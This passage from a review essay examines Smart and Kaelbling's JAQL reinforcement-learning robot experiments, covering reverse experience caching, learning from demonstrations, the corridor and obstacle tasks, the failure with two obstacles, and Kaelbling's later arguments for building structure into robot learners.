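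Smart had wanted exploration to take the robot to the edge of the area it knew and then slightly beyond. Hedger could have helped, since it can measure how far a query lies from the stored data, but the noise did not depend on this distance and often sent the robot over familiar ground. He called his exploration techniques "somewhat primitive".

### Getting more from each drive

As the corridor example showed, ordinary Q-learning passes a reward back by only one step per drive. JAQL is meant to speed this up by storing the robot's steps in a reverse experience cache. It waits until a nonzero reward arrives, then performs the updates for the stored steps in reverse order.

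In an example route through four states, the step from state 4 into the goal earns a reward of 10, with α = 0.2 and γ = 0.99. If the learner keeps a table that starts at zero, the correct action in each state has the following value.

| Updates | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One drive, forwards | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| One drive, backwards | 0.016 | 0.078 | 0.396 | 2 |
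| Ten drives, forwards | 1.17 | 3.16 | 6.18 | 8.93 |
| Ten drives, backwards | 2.45 | 4.33 | 6.71 | 8.93 |
| Eventual value | 9.70 | 9.80 | 9.90 | 10 |

If the updates run backwards through the drive, the update for state 3 already uses the new value of state 4, so all four values become positive after one drive. But the low learning rate gives each state only about a fifth of the value of the state after it. On an 80-step drive, the first state would get a value of about 10⁻⁵⁵, too small to help choose an action. In a plain table, that state would need about 320 identical drives to reach half its eventual value with backward updates, and about 400 with forward updates. Hedger should be much faster in either direction, because a high value near the goal also raises its predictions for neighbouring points.

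This may partly explain why the cache made no significant difference in the mountain-car tests. Smart's explanation is that many training runs began where the car could easily reach the goal, so rewards were already spreading quickly. With Hedger's more useful features on, the cache did seem to help early in phase two, but the advantage had gone by 500 runs. Smart expected the cache to matter more on harder tasks but did not report testing it separately on the robot.

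Reusing the drives would probably have helped more. Lin's agents also worked backwards through their experiences, but they kept them, and after each game an agent replayed between 4 and 12 of its 100 most recent ones. JAQL discards the sequence after one pass. In the four-state example, ten backward passes over a single recorded drive would raise the first value from 0.016 to 2.45 without the robot moving. Lin warns against replaying too much. If an action usually brings a penalty but once did not, an agent that keeps replaying that occasion will come to treat the action as harmless.

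Smart also proposed a technique he called show-and-tell, for use before phase one. A person puts the robot in an important place, such as the goal or a dangerous spot, and assigns a reward to it. The learner pairs the sensor readings from that place with randomly generated actions and stores each pair with that reward. Smart preferred moving the real robot to typing in coordinates, because the readings then include any quirks the sensors have at that spot.

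Smart points out that if a person rates a place too highly, the robot will go there and correct the value, but it will stay away from a place marked as bad. The designer wants this at the top of a staircase, but it also means the robot never corrects a mistaken warning. Attaching one reward to random actions is also crude, since backing away from the stairs gets the same penalty as driving down them. Smart was more worried that ordinary updates would overwrite the artificial values, and he advised building the same information into the reward function. He did not include show-and-tell among the features he tested on the mountain car.

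### Learning with and without examples

Smart tested the value of examples on the mountain-car task. People who knew the task but had no explicit knowledge of the car's dynamics supplied ten recorded drives using a graphical simulation. The car always started these drives at rest at the bottom of the valley, but in phase two it started from random positions and speeds.

The learner with examples did significantly better on reward, number of steps and success rate until about the 300th run of phase two, after which the difference was no longer significant. Its results also varied less, because the learner without examples depended on when the car first reached the top by luck. The examples made learning faster, but there is no sign that they improved the final policy. On a robot this would still be a large gain, since 300 runs of half a minute each take two and a half hours, not counting the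 time to drive the robot back to the start.

The early gap is probably somewhat exaggerated. With no data, JAQL's search for the best action happened to settle on driving left, away from the goal. A car that always drives left reaches the top from 12% of the test positions, compared with 26% for one that acts at random. A fairer comparison would have used a learner that had no examples and began by choosing actions at random.

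Lin had found a similar pattern ten years earlier. His simulated agent moved around a 25-by-25 grid, collecting food and avoiding four enemies. He made two lessons by playing the game himself, and collected all the food in both. In the easier version of the task, where the agent could exploit the symmetry between directions, the lessons made almost no difference. In the harder version, they noticeably sped up learning but did not significantly change the final performance.

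A robot task in the same paper gives a stronger argument for teaching, because the lessons did more than save time. The robot had to dock with a battery charger by driving into it. Without a teacher, it first learned to avoid obstacles and then avoided the charger too, so it never discovered the reward. After one lesson it could learn the task, and after four it learned quickly.

Smart and Kaelbling named Lin's work as the closest to theirs, but said he had assembled his sequences by hand from detailed knowledge of the robot. That description doesn't fit his grid-world lessons, which he recorded by playing, much as a joystick driver would. Lin had already argued that a teacher need not be optimal. But he called his own lessons nearly optimal, and for that reason exempted them from his rule against replaying unlikely actions, so he didn't test bad teaching either.

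The clearer difference is in the setting. Lin's results in *Reinforcement Learning for Robots Using Neural Networks* (1993) came from computer simulation, including a physically realistic simulated robot, and his 1992 methods used a short list of actions. Smart and Kaelbling's robot learned while driving down a real corridor and chose from a continuous range of turns.

### Would a model have made better use of the examples?

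Schaal's *Learning From Demonstration* reported less encouraging results from using examples to learn values. His test used a pendulum whose motor was too weak to lift it directly, so the learner had to swing it back and forth before balancing it upright. A teacher supplied five successful attempts. When Schaal used them to train the initial policy, the learner could swing the pendulum up immediately, but took as long to learn to balance it as a learner with no examples. Using them to initialise the value function didn't speed up learning either.

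The examples helped much more when the learner used them to build a model of how the pendulum moved. After every real attempt, it practised five times in simulation with this model. It then needed only two or three real attempts to swing the pendulum up and keep it there. Each recorded step shows directly what the pendulum did next, so learning the model is ordinary regression. Values are harder to learn from a few demonstrations because they depend on what would happen after actions the teacher never took.

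This seems to conflict with the mountain-car result, since both tasks involve swinging back and forth to build up energy. The most likely explanation is that Schaal's learner received a cost at every step that depended on the pendulum's angle, so it had useful feedback from the beginning, while Smart's learner had a sparse reward that the examples helped it find. The mountain-car run also ends at the top, while the pendulum has to stay balanced, which requires accurate values in a region where a small error makes it fall. Schaal also used a different learning algorithm on the pendulum because he judged that Q-learning with continuous states and actions was still too little studied. His result therefore doesn't show that Hedger would have failed, but it suggests that examples help a value learner mainly by leading it to rewards it would otherwise rarely find.

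A model also helped on real hardware. Schaal's robot arm took 10 to 20 attempts to learn to balance a pole from scratch, but only one after watching a person do it for 30 seconds. In *Robot learning from demonstration*, Atkeson and Schaal (1997) had the arm swing a pendulum up and found that copying the human movement was not enough, whereas planning with a learned model worked quickly. Models have their own errors, though. According to Smart, neither of the two kinds of model Atkeson and Schaal tried was reliable on the harder version of the task, in which the arm had to keep the pendulum balanced.

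Smart knew of these results and agreed that a model is easier to learn than a value function. JAQL's design has a place for models of actions and rewards, but he left to future work the idea of using a model of the robot's dynamics to run "thought experiments" between real drives.

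## What the robot learned, and where the method stopped

Smart and Kaelbling tried JAQL on two real driving tasks, following a corridor and reaching a target past an obstacle. In both, it controlled only the steering, while a hand-written rule set the forward speed.

### Following a corridor

The corridor was about 2 m wide. The speed rule stopped the robot if its centre came within 30 cm of a wall, and allowed the full 0.4 m a second only when it was at least 90 cm away. The robot could therefore go at full speed only within about 10 cm of the centre line, so the quickest way to the reward was to steer to the middle and stay there. The rule was also largely responsible for keeping the robot off the walls.

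The learner received the distance to the end of the corridor, the robot's position across the corridor, and the angle to a point on the centre line that stayed 20 m ahead of the robot. Smart and Kaelbling found that the robot drove much more smoothly with this angle than with its angle to the corridor itself.

They ran the experiment in two corridors with different kinds of example.

| | First corridor | Longer corridor |
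|---|---|---|
| Example driver | Simple program | Person with a joystick |
| Number of example drives | 30 | 10 |
| Average example | 110.12 steps | 189.1 steps |
| Shortest example | 92 steps | 154 steps |
| An author's best joystick driving (average) | 72.1 steps | 105 steps |

In the first corridor, after only five example drives, the learned policy averaged fewer steps in tests than the shortest example. After all 30, the difference was statistically significant. The robot then drove itself, and after 25 runs its average no longer differed significantly from the author's best driving. After 35 runs, its average was very close to 72.1 steps, with a 95% confidence interval of about two steps either way. Another 40 runs changed little.

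The graphs label the joystick driving "optimal", but it is only the best that one of the authors could manage from the test positions. It was probably close to the limit in this corridor, which was about 10 m long. At full speed the robot covers 13.3 cm in a third of a second, so it can travel at most 9.6 m in 72.1 steps. The lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that the robot drove as well as the author, though the narrow interval allows a gap of only a few steps. The interval reflects differences between starting positions, but not how much the result would vary if Smart retrained the robot from scratch. Smart reports five test positions, while Smart and Kaelbling report ten for what appear to be the same results, so one figure is probably a mistake.

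Beating the example program was less of an achievement. The program steered towards the point 20 m ahead, in a corridor half that length. Even if the robot always pointed exactly at this target, one that started half a metre off centre would still be about 30 cm off after 10 m, and the speed rule would hold it to roughly half speed all the way. The result does show that the learner wasn't copying its examples, but a programmer could probably have got much of the same improvement by aiming at a point a few metres ahead.

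In almost every set of experiments, the learner's test results got worse when it took over the driving, then improved again. Smart attributes this to the robot exploring beyond the examples, which gave it new experience that upset its value estimates. That fits the way Hedger lets each new result change the estimates for similar turns. Smart did not test the explanation, though he could have done so by switching off exploration for the first few runs. The dip matters because it comes just as the robot loses its safe driver, but at least in the first corridor, every test run still reached the end.

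Results in the longer corridor were much the same. The joystick examples were deliberately poor, and even the shortest took 47% more steps than the author's best average. Most of the improvement came while the person was still driving, and the final policy was again statistically indistinguishable from the author's best.

### Driving around an obstacle

For the other task, a person drove the robot to the target, and the program recorded the position from the wheels' odometry. The person then drove the robot to a starting point about 3 m away and placed an obstacle in between. The learner received the distance and direction to the target and to the obstacle, and the robot moved at a constant 0.1 m a second. A run succeeded when the odometry put the robot within 20 cm of the target, and failed if the laser measured an obstacle less than 10 cm away. Because odometry drifts, a run could count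 as a success when the robot was some way from the physical target. Smart accepted this and treated the odometry as correct.

Without an obstacle, the policy reached the target from all ten test positions after five joystick drives. After ten drives, its average was significantly better than any example, and after five runs of its own, its average was indistinguishable from the best manual driving.

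One obstacle made the task much harder. The policy first reached the target after learning from 15 example drives, and then from only two of the ten positions. After that, the number of successes rose steadily, apart from one lapse early in phase two. The final average again did not differ significantly from the best manual driving, but the averages cover only successful runs, so those from early in training leave out the positions that were hardest for the robot.

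Smart attributes the slow start to the distance between the penalty and the reward. The robot soon learned not to drive at the obstacle and made wild turns to avoid it. It then got lost because the value of the goal had not yet spread back to the places where these turns took it.

The discount factor of 0.9 probably made this worse. If each step lasts a third of a second, a collision with an obstacle 50 cm ahead is 12 steps away and has a discounted value of about −0.28, while a goal 2 m away is 54 steps away and worth only about 0.003. A small estimation error can easily obscure a value that small. Smart's graph of the learned values at 2 m has a scale that goes up to 0.25, which suggests that Hedger overestimated the goal's value many times over. The robot could still steer well because it only had to rank the possible turns correctly.

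Early in learning, Hedger gave the sharpest turns away from a nearby obstacle a value close to zero, as if the robot could never get back to the goal afterwards. The robot was physically able to, since one step at the maximum rate turns it by only 19 degrees, and at 0.1 m a second it can drive in a circle of 10 cm radius. The values were too low because Hedger had been trained on too little experience of recovering from such turns.

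After 15 runs of its own driving, the policy had become sensible. The robot turned harder the closer an obstacle was in its direct path, and it ignored obstacles well off to the side. As Smart moved an obstacle across the path, the preferred turn switched from one side to the other. The switch was slightly asymmetric, which he attributed to uneven experience of the two sides.

### Comparison with hand programming

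Training took about two hours for each task. In the first corridor, the training drives add up to only about 35 minutes, so the rest of the time was presumably spent on tests and on driving the robot back to the start.

Smart and Kaelbling concluded that, at least for these tasks, their system could learn good policies faster than moderately experienced programmers could write them. Their only evidence about programmers is an anecdote that novices could take up to a week to write a good wall-following program. Kaelbling described a similar experience of her own in a 2020 talk, *Doing for robots what nature did for us*. Early in her career, at the research institute SRI, she had to make a robot drive down a hallway using sonar. For weeks she changed the program, watched the robot crash and changed it again. She noticed that she, not the robot, had learned to navigate a hallway, and decided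 that in future the robot should do the learning.

But Kaelbling had been working with raw sonar readings, while the 2002 learner started from a much cleaner description of the world. To find the corridor, Smart's program took 180 laser readings, used a Hough transform (a method for detecting lines among scattered points) to pick out likely walls, and fitted a line to the readings near each one. It averaged the two lines to get the centre of the corridor and used the longest reading as the distance to the end. To find obstacles, whose size and maximum number were given in advance, it grouped nearby readings into clusters. The two hours don't include the time spent writing this code.

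A fair comparison would have given programmers the same inputs and speed rule as the learning system. With that help, Smart wrote the example program for the first corridor in a few minutes, and it reached the end, though slowly. The robot results make it plausible that learning met Smart's standard for driving quality, but nobody measured how long a reasonably experienced programmer would have needed to match the learned driving.

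### Two obstacles

The method failed with a second obstacle. The state now had six numbers, the distance and direction to the target and to each obstacle, and the rate of turn brought the total to seven. Smart saw signs of learning, but the robot never found the goal, even after extended training.

Smart thought part of the problem was a lack of data. On a crude estimate, if each new dimension needs ten times as much experience, adding two dimensions turns two hours of training into 200. He also suspected that part of the problem was the straight-line distance Hedger used to decide which stored points were relevant. Suppose the target and the nearer obstacle are in the same places on two occasions, but the other obstacle is 1 m off to the side on one occasion and 3 m on the other. The best turn may well be the same. Yet the two states are 2 units apart, as far as if the target had moved 2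 m, so Hedger may make little use of one when it estimates the other.

Smart doesn't discuss two other possible causes. His clustering program began by assigning laser readings to obstacles at random, and he mentions no step that then put the obstacles in a fixed order. Without one, the same scene could reach the learner as two quite different states, depending on which obstacle the program numbered first. This could not happen with a single obstacle. The low discount factor may also have hurt more here, since a longer detour reduces the goal's discounted value further.

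Smart proposed measuring the distance between two states by the number of steps the robot needs to get from one to the other. This would be hard to calculate in a continuous space, but it would reflect what the robot can do.

### Why a general decision model wastes experience

Three years later, Smart and Terran Lane of the University of New Mexico criticized the framework itself in a deliberately inflammatory paper, *Why (PO)MDPs Lose for Spatial Tasks and What to Do About It*. The paper appeared in the *Workshop on Rich Representations for Reinforcement Learning* (2005), edited by Driessens, Fern and van Otterlo. A Markov decision process (MDP) is the usual mathematical model behind reinforcement learning. It consists of the possible states and actions, the probability of each next state, and the rewards. The next state is assumed to depend only on the current state and action. In the partially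 observable version, the POMDP, the agent cannot see the state directly.

Lane and Smart argued that these models are too general for a robot moving through space. In an MDP, any state could in principle lead to any other, so the learner has to discover from experience that a robot can't jump between distant places. The model also doesn't capture that two stretches of straight road call for the same driving, or that a route across a city needs a different kind of description from the control of a steering wheel. It mixes facts about the surroundings with facts about the vehicle, so a driver who changed cars would have to learn the city again. Its natural form is a list of separate states, which leaves out the fact that nearby positions usually need similar actions.

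They proposed building these spatial facts into the learner. Lane had shown that a robot travelling between two points will very probably stay within an ellipse around the route, so a planner can ignore everything outside it. Smart had been working on value functions made of small overlapping regions, each with its own local coordinates. In a simple example world with a block in the middle, there are only thirteen types of region, such as an empty area or a wall on one side, or four if the learner treats rotated versions as the same. A robot that has learned to round one corner could then use that experience at all the others.

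This would help with the kind of waste seen with two obstacles, where the robot had to learn about each combination of positions separately. But some of the criticisms apply only weakly to the 2002 system, because Smart's inputs were already distances and directions relative to the robot, and Hedger generalised between nearby states. Lane and Smart called their results preliminary, and they did not return to the two-obstacle task.

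### Kaelbling on what engineers should build in

Kaelbling has also come to favour more structure, though the idea was not new to her. In her 2020 talk she showed a slide from 1995 on which she had written that an intelligent agent needs "lots of structure and many small circumscribed learning problems", and said she still believed it. The corridor experiment fits this description well, because people had supplied the inputs and the speed control and left the robot one small thing to learn. The 2002 work does not reflect a belief in learning from scratch that she later gave up.

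In her later talk, Kaelbling had a much larger aim, a robot that could make tea in any kitchen. She thought a robot that started reinforcement learning on delivery would ruin the kitchen before it learned how. She distinguished learning in the factory, where engineers can use a simulator and are limited mainly by computation, from learning in the world, where every mistake does harm. For learning in the world, she wanted researchers to count all the reward and damage from the first step. Smart and Kaelbling's robot learned in the world, but their graphs show how well the policy did in tests with learning switched off. By her later standard, they should also have reported the total reward and damage during training, including the bad runs just after the learner took control.

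The shortage of data remained Kaelbling's main concern. In *The foundation of efficient robot learning* (2020), she observed that breakthroughs in computer vision and language processing had not yet transformed general-purpose robotics. Robots need data from acting in many real environments, and such data are expensive to collect. She expected progress to require new algorithms, ideas from natural systems and several levels of machine learning.

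Kaelbling has changed her mind about what a robot should learn. JAQL learned the values of actions for one task, which are of little use for another. In a 2021 class, *Leveraging model-learning for extreme generalization*, she recommended learning models of the world instead. If a robot learns separately what happens when it pushes a cup or opens a door, it can combine these models to plan for new goals. She argued, informally, that such models need less data and that a robot can add to them without disturbing what it already knows.

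Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez (2025), in *Rationally Engineering Rational Robots*, developed this into a design for general-purpose robots. Engineers choose the main modules, and the robot learns much of their content before delivery and keeps learning in its new home. They maintain that training several small modules can take exponentially less data than training one large one. The two-obstacle failure illustrates the problem they want to avoid, since a system with a reusable module for getting around one obstacle would not have to learn every pair of positions afresh. They concede that policies learned with little built-in structure have substantially outperformed more heavily engineered methods at walking and at handling objects dexterously, and that these policies run fast enough for quick control. But they doubt that, without additional structure, this approach can scale to everything a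 household robot must do.

In her most recent published interview, *The role of rationality in modern robotics*, Kaelbling told Giancarlo Sciascia (2026) that engineers should build in facts that hold everywhere, such as basic physics and the geometry of movement, along with useful ways of processing data. The robot should learn the detailed models and policies, particularly those that connect sensing to movement. These include steering from laser data, so she has kept that part of the 2002 position. Because planning with a model is slow, she also wants the robot to turn its solutions to common problems into fast policies and save explicit reasoning for unusual ones.

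She also gave Sciascia a test for purely data-driven methods. If each new ability needs about as much additional data as the last, the robot isn't really generalising. JAQL fails this test because each of its two tasks needed its own inputs, its own examples and about two hours of training, and experience in the corridor didn't help the robot get around an obstacle.

Building in more structure will help only if engineers can choose it well. Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez acknowledge the worry, which they associate with Richard Sutton, that people will build in assumptions that turn out to be wrong. Smart's hand-built inputs show how easily this can happen. They worked only if the robot was already in a corridor and could see its end, or if somebody had told the program the number and size of the obstacles to expect. A robot that makes tea in strangers' kitchens would need assumptions that hold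 far more widely.
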